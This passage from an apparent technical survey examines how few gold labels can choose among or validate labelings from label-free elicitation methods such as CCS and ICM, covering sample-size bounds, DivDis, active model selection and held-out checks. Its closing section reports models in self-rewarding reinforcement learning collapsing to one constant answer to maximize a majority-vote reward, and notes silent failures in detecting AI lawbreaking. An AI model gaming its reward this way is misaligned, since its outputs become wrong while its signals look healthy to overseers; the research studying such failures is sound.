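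Choosing the wrong direction lowers the 70% probe's accuracy by 40 points, so its expected accuracy is 58% with one label, 63.5% with five and 66.9% with eleven. *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples* (Castelli and Cover, 1995) analyzes the general case. It assumes an unlimited supply of unlabeled examples, from which a learner can recover the two groups exactly but can't tell which label belongs to which group. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of R, one label reduces the expected error from one half to 2R(1 − R). With R = 0.3 that is 42%, matching the 58% accuracy above. Further labels shrink the remaining excess error exponentially. For a simple majority vote, each extra label eventually multiplies the risk of a wrong choice by about 2√(R(1 − R)), which is 0.92 for the 70% probe and 0.6 for the 90% one. A second paper by Castelli and Cover, published in 1996, extends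 the analysis to groups whose relative sizes are unknown.

The result is encouraging, but Balcan and Blum (2010) point out in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* that it essentially requires the data to contain only one natural distinction. They consider this assumption too strong for most real tasks, since a collection of documents can usually be divided in several plausible ways. One example is the set of political statements that Llama sorted by party instead of by truth. A user with such a dataset faces the harder problem of choosing among several candidate labelings and the inverted version of each.

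### One candidate is exactly right

Now suppose one of K candidate labelings is right about every item. Elimination is then very efficient, because the user can discard any candidate that gets a single gold label wrong.

Balcan and Blum analyze a case with four candidates. Each example comes in two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it, and the learner looks for a rule that gives the same answer from either view. If the two views are independent of each other once the correct label is fixed, they prove that any highly consistent rule must be close to one of four things: the truth, its reverse, "always yes" or "always no". Two well-chosen labels settle the matter:

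1. Label any item. If the answer is yes, discard "always no" and whichever of the truth and its reverse says no.
2. Find an item on which the two remaining candidates differ. This needs no gold label, because the user can read both candidates' answers.
3. Label that item and discard the candidate that gets it wrong.

One label can be enough if the learner first uses unlabeled data to rule out the two constant answers. This depends on the independence condition, which the two halves of a contrast pair do not meet. In the "Banana" experiment, both halves ended in the same word, so a fifth candidate labeling was as consistent as the other four.

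With more candidates, the best question to label is one that half of the remaining candidates label yes and half label no. Each such label halves the number of candidates, so log₂ K labels are enough to choose among K candidates, or ten labels for Burns's 1,024. No method can reliably use fewer. But the data may not contain questions that split the candidates evenly. If each wrong candidate makes only one mistake, on a question that every other candidate gets right, each label removes at most one candidate, and choosing among 1,024 could take 1,023 labels.

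Random labels need a different calculation. Let d be the fraction of items on which a wrong candidate errs.

- The candidate passes one random label with probability 1 − d, and n independent labels with probability (1 − d)ⁿ.
- There are K − 1 wrong candidates, so if each errs on at least a fraction d, the chance that any of them passes all n labels is at most (K − 1)(1 − d)ⁿ.
- To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have n ≥ ln((K − 1)/δ) / d.

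With eight candidates and a 5% risk of failure, the logarithm is ln(7/0.05) = 4.94. If every wrong candidate errs on at least 20% of the items, 25 random labels are enough. If some err on only 2%, the number rises to 248. (Using (1 − d)ⁿ without the approximation in the last step gives 23 and 245.) Halving would need only three labels in either case, if suitable questions exist.

Small errors take many labels to find. That may not matter to a user who would be happy with a labeling that is 98% right, but it does matter if the errors fall in one important place. In the topic experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, some probes did well on thirteen topics but gave the wrong answer about companies. Suppose a user has to choose between such a probe and a correct one, and all fourteen topics are equally common. The two probes differ on one item in fourteen, so the user needs 41 random labels for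 a 95% chance of seeing the difference, but only one label if it is for an item about a company.

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With d = 0.2 and a 5% risk, going from eight candidates to a million raises the number of random labels from 25 to 85. Even the 2¹⁰⁰ directions that Burns's critics counted would require only 362. With 95% confidence, those labels would remove every candidate that errs on 20% or more of the items, but they wouldn't single out the truth, because many of the directions err on far less than 20%. The calculation also assumes that the user can search so many candidates for one that fits all the labels, which may not be feasible.

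Balcan and Blum turn this reasoning into a general theory of what consistency contributes. They give each candidate a compatibility score, which measures how well it fits the unlabeled data, and use it to shrink the field before any labels are spent. If the truth is in the field and perfectly compatible, the number of labels that suffices to reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

n = (1/ε) × [ln(number of highly compatible candidates) + ln(2/δ)]

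Here, a candidate is "highly compatible" if its incompatibility is at most ε. With eight such candidates, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives 29 labels. This is slightly more than 25 because half of the allowed risk covers the possibility that the unlabeled sample was misleading.

The formula also shows when consistency does not help. If all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of labeling a thousand items are equally compatible, the gold label on one item gives no information about the others. A user who guesses the unlabeled items would have to label 600 of the thousand to expect 80% accuracy. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* proves a general version of this result. When every labeling is allowed, even complete knowledge of the unlabeled data does not reduce the number of labels needed. When each candidate labeling must match one of n yes-or-no features, that knowledge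 can reduce the number by a factor on the order of log n. The reduction therefore comes from the assumption that links the labels to the data, which in ICM is mutual predictability.

### When every candidate makes mistakes

Real candidates are rarely perfect, so a user who discards each candidate after one mistake will often discard good ones. A labeling that is right 90% of the time has only a 7% chance of passing 25 random labels without a mistake. The user instead has to choose the candidate with the fewest mistakes, which takes more labels because a worse candidate can make fewer mistakes by chance.

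To see how many more, compare the best candidate with one rival. For each labeled item, write +1 if only the best candidate is right, −1 if only the rival is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Over the whole dataset, the average of these scores is the difference between the two accuracies. Call it the gap. The rival can tie or win on the trusted set only if the average score there is zero or less, which means that it has fallen short of its expected value by at least the gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent numbers strays from its expected value, says that the probability of this is at most e^(−n × gap²/2). Adding up the risk from all K − 1 rivals gives

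n ≥ (2/gap²) × ln((K − 1)/δ)

With a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% risk, this works out to 600 random labels to choose between two candidates and 989 to choose among eight. Choosing a probe's layer and direction in a 32-layer model means comparing 64 candidates, two per layer, which raises the number to 1,428. If one of eight candidates were perfect and the others erred on at least 10% of the items, 50 labels would be enough.

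Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) derive a similar bound in *Diversify and Disambiguate* for choosing among several classifiers that fit the same training data. Their bound is (2/gap²) × ln(2K/δ), or 1,154 labels for the example with eight candidates. It is larger because they require every candidate's measured error to lie within half the gap of its true value, whereas choosing only requires comparing each rival directly with the best candidate. In Balcan and Blum's theory, the number of labels needed also grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε when no candidate is perfect, so halving the tolerated error ε requires about four times as many labels.

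Users seldom know the gap in advance, but they can enter in its place the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's accuracy is then within that amount of the best candidate's, no matter how many candidates are close to the best. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), which studies how to choose a language model on a small labeling budget, measures both the chance of finding the best model and the extra loss from using the one chosen. These measures can differ greatly. For example, a user who tosses a coin between two candidates that are one point apart will pick the worse one half the time, but will lose only half a point of accuracy on average.

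### Labels are worth most where the candidates disagree

The figure of 600 labels for two candidates is also pessimistic, because the bound covers the worst case and doesn't account for good candidates usually agreeing on most items. Suppose one candidate is 80% accurate, the other is 70% accurate, and they differ on 30% of the items. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they differ. So only the first is right on 20% of all items, only the second is right on 10%, both are right on 60%, and both are wrong on 10%.

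| Outcome | Share of all items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60% |
| Only the better candidate right | 20% |
| Only the worse candidate right | 10% |
| Both wrong | 10% |

A label on an item in the first or last row adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot help the user choose. Only labels from the disagreement set, the 30% of items on which the candidates differ, are useful. The better candidate is right on two thirds of those items, so choosing between the candidates is the same problem as choosing the direction of a probe that is 67% accurate. With 23 labels from the disagreement set, the risk of a wrong choice is 4.8%, compared with 5.6% for 21 labels.

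Only 30% of random labels fall in the disagreement set, so it takes about 77 to get 23 useful ones. The risk with 77 random labels is also about 5%, though slightly higher than with 23 chosen from that set, because the number of useful labels varies from sample to sample.

The advantage depends on how often the candidates agree. In each row of the next table, the better candidate is 10 points more accurate, and the user accepts a risk of about 5%. The last column shows how many random labels would, on average, contain enough disagreements.

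| Share of items on which they differ | Better candidate right on those items | Labels placed there | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 9 | 45 |
| 30% | 67% | 23 | 77 |
| 60% | 58% | about 95 | about 160 |
| 100% | 55% | about 270 | about 270 |

If one candidate labeling is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other and they differ on only 10% of the items, the better one must be right on all of those items, and a single label from among them is enough to identify it. So for a given accuracy gap, nearly identical candidates are the easiest to separate, provided that the user labels items on which they disagree. Mirror-image candidates disagree on every item, so every random label is useful and there is nothing to gain from choosing which items to label.

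The idea is an old one in machine learning. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) with the standard algorithm and defines the region of disagreement as the items on which at least two of the remaining candidates give different answers. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which works for any number of candidates:

1. Start with all the candidates.
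2. Draw some unlabeled items and skip any on which all the remaining candidates agree.
3. Get gold labels for the other items.
4. Keep the candidates whose estimated error is low, work out where they still disagree, and repeat.

Skipping items on which all remaining candidates agree doesn't change their ranking. If one of them is perfect, the shared answer must be right. Otherwise it may be wrong, but the mistake counts equally against every candidate. The disagreement set shrinks as candidates drop out, so later labels go to finer distinctions. When even the best candidate can err, the rule in step 4 must be lenient enough to keep it when it happens to get a few labeled items wrong.

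With many candidates, requiring only that some of them disagree on an item may not help much. Suppose seven wrong candidates each err on a separate 10% of the items. The disagreement set then covers 70% of the data, and each label drawn from it counts against only one of the seven. A better method would look for items that divide the candidates more evenly, or that separate the current leaders. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) does this with a running estimate of the probability that each model is the best. Before choosing each item to label, the method calculates how much a label on each candidate item would reduce the uncertainty on average, and it selects the most informative one. Over half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*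 (2025) applies the same general approach to language models and reports cutting the number of labels by up to 84.78% when a near-best model is good enough.

Choosing where to label has two drawbacks. Lee and colleagues note that random labels can be collected in advance, since they do not depend on the candidates. Labels in a disagreement set can be collected only once the candidates exist, and a new set of candidates may disagree on different examples. The selected labels also do not directly measure overall accuracy. In the worked example, the candidates would score about 67% and 33% on the disagreement set, although their true accuracies are 80% and 70%.

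Near-duplicates can make the number of candidates look larger than it is. Fifty training runs of CCS, for example, may produce only three distinct labelings, apart from trivial differences. Balcan and Blum replace each cluster of similar candidates with one representative before using any labels. If the user chooses as before, and wrong candidates err on at least 20% of the items, this reduces the number of random labels needed from 35 to 19. The saving is modest because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but grouping the candidates first also prevents a more serious mistake.

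### How a few labels can choose the wrong thing

The mistake is to search for any labeling that is consistent and fits the gold labels. Balcan and Blum give an example in which the data form a network, where linked items probably have the same label. A labeling is more compatible the fewer linked pairs it labels differently. Suppose 1,000 items fall into two groups of 500, one true and one false. Every item is linked to all the others in its group, and 25,000 links run between the groups.

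The correct labeling breaks those 25,000 links. Suppose the user has gold labels for ten items in each group and searches for the most compatible labeling that fits all twenty. Marking the ten known true items as true and everything else as false fits every gold label and breaks only about 5,400 links. This labeling is more compatible than the correct one, but it is right on only 51% of the items.

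Picking representatives first avoids this. The absurd labeling differs from "always false" on ten items, so "always false" represents it and gets half of the gold labels wrong. The formulas for K candidates therefore apply when the user fixes the list before looking at the labels. If the search can adjust its candidates to fit the labels, the effective number of candidates may be far larger than the number the user compares.

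Choosing also fails if none of the candidate labelings is good. A selection rule always returns a winner, and with enough bad candidates the winner can match the gold labels by chance. Ten gold labels would be enough to find the true labeling among 1,024 candidates if it were there and the questions split the candidates evenly. But if all 1,024 were made by tossing coins, there would be a 63% chance that at least one matched all ten labels. Ten more labels would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

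Balcan and Blum distinguish the labels used to choose a labeling from those used to confirm the choice. Their one-label result depends on the truth being fully compatible with the data. If this is "more of a 'hope' than a belief", they add, the user needs a further sample on the order of 1/ε labels to validate the result. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* similarly finds that labels become relatively more valuable when a model that infers hidden labels from statistical patterns makes wrong assumptions, because learning from unlabeled data alone then adds a bias. When the assumptions are correct, a labeled example is worth a constant factor more than an unlabeled one.

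The last assumption to drop is that the gold labels are always correct. Even rare errors can make strict elimination discard the right candidate. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the right candidate passes ten halving questions only 60% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent labels per question raises this to 93%, but requires 30 labels instead of 10.

Counting mistakes works better when the labels contain random errors. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 70%, suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. The better candidate then matches 63% of the labels in the disagreement set instead of 67%, and the user needs 37 labels instead of 23. However, the items on which good candidates disagree are often hard for people too, so the error rate on them may be well above the average for the trusted set. If it is 30%, the user needs about 150 labels.

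Errors that follow a pattern are much worse, because more labels do not correct them. Suppose one candidate is the truth and the other is informed human opinion, and they differ on 10% of the items. The annotators are right on every item where the candidates agree, but follow human opinion on 60% of the items where they differ. Overall, 94% of the trusted labels are correct, which most people would consider good. But the opinion candidate matches 60% of the labels in the disagreement set, so it will probably win. The user picks the truth only 24.7% of the time with 11 labels from that set, and only 17.4% of the time with 21. These are the same figures as in the first row of the table for probes, except that collecting more labels now makes the right choice less likely.

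## Has choosing with a few labels worked in experiments?

In several experiments, mostly with image classifiers, a handful of labels was enough to pick out a good candidate. The best-known method is Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), from Lee and colleagues. It starts from labels that are correct but ambiguous. Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can then get every picture right by recognizing either the animal or the background. Label-free elicitation uses no training labels, but it similarly leaves the user with several candidates that fit the available evidence equally well.

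### How DivDis builds and chooses its candidates

1. Build one neural network with several heads. A head is a small output layer on top of the shared network, and each head is one candidate.
2. Train every head to label the source pictures correctly.
3. In the same training run, show the heads unlabeled target pictures, which include cows on sand, and penalize any pair of heads whose answers there depend on each other. An optional extra penalty discourages a head from giving one answer to everything.
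4. Rank the target pictures by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and get gold labels for the top few.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of those labels right.

The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between two heads, the number of bits that one head's answer reveals about the other's. If each head answers "cow" half the time, the penalty depends only on how often they agree.

| Share of target pictures on which two heads agree | Mutual information |
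|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

Two heads that always disagree get the full penalty because they use the same feature but give opposite answers. This keeps DivDis from training a head that only reverses another head's predictions. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background get no penalty if cows and camels appear equally often on both backgrounds.

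Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. For training they kept only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured worst-group accuracy, a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. An ensemble of two ordinary networks scored 34.8%, while DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels to choose between them.

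Almost none of that improvement comes from the labels alone. When Lee and colleagues chose between two ordinary networks in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%. Independently trained networks tend to rely on the same easy feature, so both candidates make similar mistakes. The diversity step produces a good candidate, which researchers can then identify using the labels.

On the modified Waterbirds and a similar set of celebrity photographs, four target labels were enough for DivDis to outperform two other methods that had 128. One of these added the labeled examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer.

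In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the goal was a head that identified the vehicle. Labeling the one picture on which the heads differed most was enough to pick the better head, while random labeling needed about 32 labels. The chosen head was a little over 75% accurate, and a head that identified the digit instead would be right half the time, so one label from a random disagreement should pick the wrong head about one time in four. DivDis probably did better because it chooses the picture on which the two heads disagree most confidently, where the better head is more likely to be right.

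Results on less artificial data were mixed. On tumor images from a hospital that was not in the training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabeled images. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC only from 0.717 to 0.737. On the original celebrity photographs, where hair color and gender were correlated but not perfectly, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method that gives extra weight to hard training examples reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels.

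### What happens when the right candidate is missing

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied DivDis and a related method, D-BAT. It assumed that the user always picks the best head, as if gold labels were unlimited, so any failure in its experiments comes from the candidate heads and could not be fixed with more labels.

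The first weakness was that both methods needed a particular kind of unlabeled data. DivDis did best when the misleading feature gave the right answer on half of the unlabeled pictures, which is consistent with the table above. If the background matches the animal in 90% of them, a correct animal head and a background head share 0.53 bits of information, and training can reduce the penalty by making the animal head less accurate. D-BAT rewards outright disagreement, so it did best when the misleading feature was always wrong. Away from these ideal conditions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Users cannot easily check whether their data meets these conditions, because measuring how often a misleading feature is right requires gold labels. The conditions would also be unlikely to hold when separating the truth from informed human opinion, since the two may agree on most questions.

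The choice of pretrained network mattered nearly as much. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and networks' scores on a standard image benchmark did not predict which would work. Adding heads did not make up for a worse network. With the second-best network on the modified Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% for two, three, four and five heads. Performance dropped with 64 heads.

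Benoit and colleagues also proved that a long and varied list can consist entirely of bad candidates. Take four yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are Yes, No, Yes, No. The following seven labelings each agree with the truth on at most two questions, and no two of them agree with each other on more than two:

- Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes
- Yes, Yes, No, No
- Yes, No, No, Yes
- No, No, No, No
- No, Yes, No, Yes
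- No, No, Yes, Yes
- No, Yes, Yes, No

The proof counts a list as diverse if no two candidates agree on more than half of the questions. This list meets that standard, but its best member does no better than guessing. DivDis would penalize the three mirror-image pairs in it, but keeping only one labeling from each pair would not make the remaining ones better. For larger datasets, such a list can have almost twice as many candidates as questions. Diversity therefore helps only if something else, such as what the network learned in pretraining, steers the candidates toward meaningful features.

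DivDis may not find the feature the user wants, even when the data has four meaningful ones. Lee and colleagues combined four small images into one picture, and each of the four predicted the label perfectly in the training data. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate. The best head for the photographs was only 53.4% accurate, against an upper bound of 68.7%, so a user who wanted the photograph feature would have had no good head to choose.

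A newer method, HyRe, weights the heads instead of keeping only one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applied it to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. HyRe trains many heads on the same general preference data, then gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−mistakes), counting its mistakes on one to five labeled comparisons from the target user. A head with no mistakes therefore gets 7.4 times the weight of a head with two. Weighting is safer than strict elimination when a label may be wrong. HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks.

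HyRe reweights the heads of an ensemble, so it can only combine what those heads have learned. In a test on harmlessness, the unweighted ensemble picked the preferred reply 50.9% of the time, and HyRe raised this to 57.7%. A model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%, so HyRe closed less than a third of the gap between the unweighted ensemble and the fine-tuned model.

### Choosing among models trained without labels

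The candidates in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) are closer to those of label-free elicitation, because they were trained without labels. The aim was a disentangled representation, which describes a picture with separate numbers for properties such as shape, color and position. Earlier work had proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee this without built-in assumptions. In practice, only some training runs produced good representations, and it was hard to tell which ones without labels.

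Locatello and colleagues trained 23,040 models in groups of 36. The models in a group used the same method, with six settings and six random starts for each setting. The researchers then scored every model on either 100 or 1,000 labeled pictures and chose the best in each group. With 100 labels, two of the three scoring rules already ranked the models in much the same order as most of the measures computed on 10,000 test pictures. The third rule, which requires training a classifier first, became much more reliable with 1,000 labels. Replacing 10% of the label values with random ones or rounding the values to five levels did little harm.

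This is good evidence that a few labels can rank unsupervised models, but 100 labels carried more information here than they would in a true-or-false task, because each one described every property of a picture. In one dataset, the type of object alone had 183 possible values, so naming it could supply up to 7.5 bits, compared with at most one bit from a true-or-false label.

The labels were usually more useful in training than in selection. A second set of runs used 90 of the 100 labels for training and the other ten to choose among the results. This approach beat unsupervised training followed by selection in 70.5% of trials, but each approach won half the time when the labels covered only two properties of each picture.

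### Candidates that are too much alike

Choosing with a few labels has worked much less well when the candidates were variations on one idea. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested it on prompts, using nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to complete facts such as a person's place of birth. The 41 types of fact had an average of 12 prompt wordings each, and a user had five labeled examples for choosing one.

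The five examples also had to serve as the demonstrations in the prompt. To score a wording by cross-validation, the experimenters put four examples in the prompt, recorded the probability the model gave to the fifth example's answer, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They also tested a second rule, which scored each answer using only the examples before it. On average, the chosen wordings were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best.

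The choice was less reliable than the averages suggest. For most model sizes, the wording chosen by cross-validation beat an average one only about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy. With the largest model, GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Increasing the number of labels from five to 40 did not consistently improve results in the models tested, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters.

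The sample-size bounds for imperfect candidates make that failure less surprising. In the worst case, guaranteeing a choice within six points of the best of 12 wordings takes about 3,000 random labels, far more than 40. The wordings all ask the same question and differ mainly in which answers the model happens to miss. In a separate experiment, Perez and colleagues used 32 labels to choose among 16 combinations of training settings. The average combination scored 73.9, the best scored 77.2, and the chosen ones scored 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection rule. Their preliminary analysis suggested that beating an average combination would take several thousand examples.

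*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) found a similar problem in image recognition. Semi-supervised methods train on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, but their developers often tuned them on validation sets much larger than the labeled training set. The paper trained several methods on photographs of house numbers, using 1,000 labels for each, and compared them on validation sets of different sizes, with ten sets of each size. Validation sets of 1,000 labels were enough to tell some methods apart. With 100 labels, a more realistic number, the variation between validation sets was larger than the differences between the methods.

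Comparing the methods on the same pictures cancels out some of the noise, but it did not solve this. Two of the methods had error rates of 5.65% and 7.19%, a difference of about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pictures. Estimating one method's error to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 20,000 labels by the paper's calculation. Choosing between methods requires less precision, but the experiment shows that a small set of labels can still be too few when the methods have similar error rates.

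### Letting the candidates pick the questions

Active model selection reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which items to label. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, tested a method called Model Selector on more than 1,500 pretrained classifiers and 16 datasets. It needed up to 94.15% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best classifier, and up to 72.41% fewer to find one within a percentage point of the best.

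Kay and colleagues improved on it in 2025 with CODA, the method that often needed fewer than 25 labels to find a near-best model. CODA first treats the combined vote of all the candidates as a provisional answer key and uses it to estimate how often each model mistakes one class for another. It revises these estimates as gold labels arrive. CODA did better than five other approaches on 18 of 26 tasks. In its best case, the models it chose over the first 100 labels were on average 0.02 percentage points less accurate than the best candidate, compared with 2.2 points for the next-best approach.

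In CODA's worst case, the models it chose averaged 22 points below the best model, compared with 3.7 points for random labeling. One class in that task was far more common than the other, but CODA underestimated the imbalance, and after about 70 labels it chose a model that gave the same answer for every example. CODA also did worse than random labeling on Civil Comments, where the best model was 98% accurate on the common class but only 54% on the rare one. Kay and colleagues call these failures exceptional, since CODA worked on some other unbalanced datasets. Label-free elicitation could be more prone to them, because the classes are extremely unbalanced in real searches for malicious code. A provisional answer key is also risky if most of the candidates share a mistake. For example, if seven of eight labelings follow political stance instead of truth, the vote will too, and the gold labels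 will have to outweigh it.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, published in May 2026. Its method, Select-LLM, tracks the probability that each model is the best and requests the next label for the question on which the most likely candidates' answers differ most. It needs only the models' text, so it works for models available only through a company's interface. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method.

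Despite these savings, choosing early can still be risky. On the math problems in GSM8K, when Select-LLM had enough labels to find the best model in 70% of runs, the model it chose in the worst 5% of runs scored at least 14.4% below the best one. The same figure for random labeling was 2.4%. With enough labels to be right in 80% of runs, Select-LLM's figure fell to 2.2%. The method begins with unusual questions on which the models agree least, and a good model may happen to do badly on them. A user who stops after a few labels could therefore do worse than with a random sample.

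### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests the choice that a user of label-free elicitation faces. A direct test would run CCS or ICM many times on one dataset, group near-identical results, and choose among the groups with perhaps ten or twenty gold labels. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Canavan and colleagues came close with their ensembles of probes, but they added up the probes' scores instead of choosing among the probes.

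Their results suggest that choosing could help. The ensembles of principal-component probes passed the test on political statements, and bootstrapped prompting passed the test on news comments, so a shortlist of these two methods would have included one that passed each time. A few gold labels on the items where the two disagreed might have shown which one. But passing only means tracking the right property better than the wrong one, so the chosen method could still be inaccurate.

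The same approach would probably fail on the poems about the sun, where Wen and colleagues found ICM no better than guessing. Running ICM fifty times would probably give fifty labelings unrelated to the sun, and gold labels would only identify the one that matched them best by chance.

Choosing with a few labels succeeded mainly when the candidates were far apart and included a good one. DivDis met both conditions on Waterbirds. One prompt wording was best, but it was too close to the others for 40 labels to identify it reliably. Choosing between the two ordinary networks failed because neither was good. Users can check how often their candidates disagree before collecting any labels, though the seven labelings above show that wide disagreement does not mean any candidate is right. To find out whether the chosen candidate is good, users need gold labels that they did not use to choose it.

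## Can a small held-out set reveal failure and measure accuracy?

Twenty-five gold labels can usually expose a labeling that has collapsed to guessing, but even a hundred will often miss a failure that affects one case in a hundred. A held-out check compares a finished labeling with gold labels that played no part in producing or choosing it. Canavan and colleagues explain that this check matters because label-free methods are most useful on tasks for which nobody has gold labels, where nobody can see that a method has gone wrong. Their example is a method that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Developers could test it only on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where label-free methods do well, so a weakness on the real task could be a silent failure, a wrong result that looks like a success on every signal available without labels.

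The most obvious of these signals is the method's own confidence. Canavan and colleagues tested it by mixing math solutions with political claims about what is right or desirable, which have no objective answer. A good method would be confident about the math and undecided about the politics. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math, with 50% meaning equal confidence about both. Every label-free method scored below 60%, although some ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. High confidence therefore did not separate questions the model could answer from questions with no objective answer.

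### A labeling that improved and then collapsed

The clearest case of a hidden failure comes from Shrivastava and colleagues' attempt to reproduce ICM with its published code. On Alpaca's reply comparisons, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46%, slightly below chance, before the search had finished labeling its batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. ICM's developers confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

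Stopping the search when accuracy peaked would have avoided the poor Alpaca result. Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to report the peak because finding it requires a good validation set, which users of an unsupervised method cannot assume they have. Accuracy also stayed high only briefly. The published code, rather than the method, may have caused the failure, but a user who ran that code without labels would still have ended up with the 46% labeling. The paper's plots show accuracy but not ICM's own score, so it is unclear whether a user watching the score would have noticed a problem.

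A few gold labels would have been enough to detect the collapse to 46%. Suppose the user has 25, drawn at random from the batch, and treats fewer than 16 matches as a sign of failure. This rule raises a false alarm about 7% of the time at the 75% peak and misses the collapse about 5% of the time. Detecting the smaller drop on the blog posts, from 65% to 60%, with error risks of 5% takes about 1,000 random labels. A user who had saved both labelings would need fewer, because they could label only the examples where the two differ.

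### Collapse when a model rewards itself

Similar collapses are common in label-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Without gold labels, a popular reward is agreement with the model's own majority vote. If 20 of 32 answers to a math problem are "12", those 20 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

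Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model this way on 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. Its accuracy on three separate tests roughly doubled at first, keeping pace with training on gold answers. After 400 to 600 training steps, accuracy began to fall while the reward suddenly rose. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by much the same final answer, whatever the problem. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward because the model then always agrees with itself.

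*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples in which a 3-billion-parameter model worked out the right answer but then gave 0 as its final answer. It correctly calculated that a chemistry problem called for 68.4 grams of sugar, and it found the right formula for the top speed of a wheel in a physics problem. All the sampled answers were 0, so the reward was a perfect 1.0.

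Other rewards have the same problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, such as one that rewards the model for giving high probability to its own words. Tuning changed when the model got worse but almost never prevented it, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. The number of training problems mattered more. Over 600 steps, runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed.

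Researchers have tried to catch collapse early by watching signals that need no labels. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning failures, recommends tracking entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. In a typical collapse it drops from 0.4 to below 0.05. Another signal is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Each signal has a weakness:

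| Signal | In collapsing runs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | Rose toward 1 | Also approached 1 in a healthy run on 32 problems |
| KL divergence | Jumped as accuracy fell | After 600 steps, a run on 512 problems had moved only about twice as far as a healthy one on 32 |
| Entropy | Usually fell | Also falls, more slowly, with gold answers; one collapsed model wrote nearly random text |
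| Length of answers | Shrank under one reward, while others caused repetition | The pattern depends on the reward |

These signals are still worth watching, since a sudden jump in reward or KL divergence is a good reason to stop and look. But a calm reading does not show that the answers are right. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives an example in which the obvious signs all look healthy. The paper first explains why collapse depends on the number of problems. With N problems, a parameter that affects only one of them gets 1/N of the training signal, whereas a parameter that pushes all answers the same way collects the signal from every problem. Adding problems slows the settling of individual answers, which gives the shared push more time to grow. In a simplified model with two possible answers, collapse sets in above roughly

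N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems. Here λ is the strength of the shared influence, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, and G is larger when the model is less sure of its initial answers. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and moderately unsure initial answers, the threshold was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level. Above it, accuracy fell to chance. The majority-vote reward rose in both cases.

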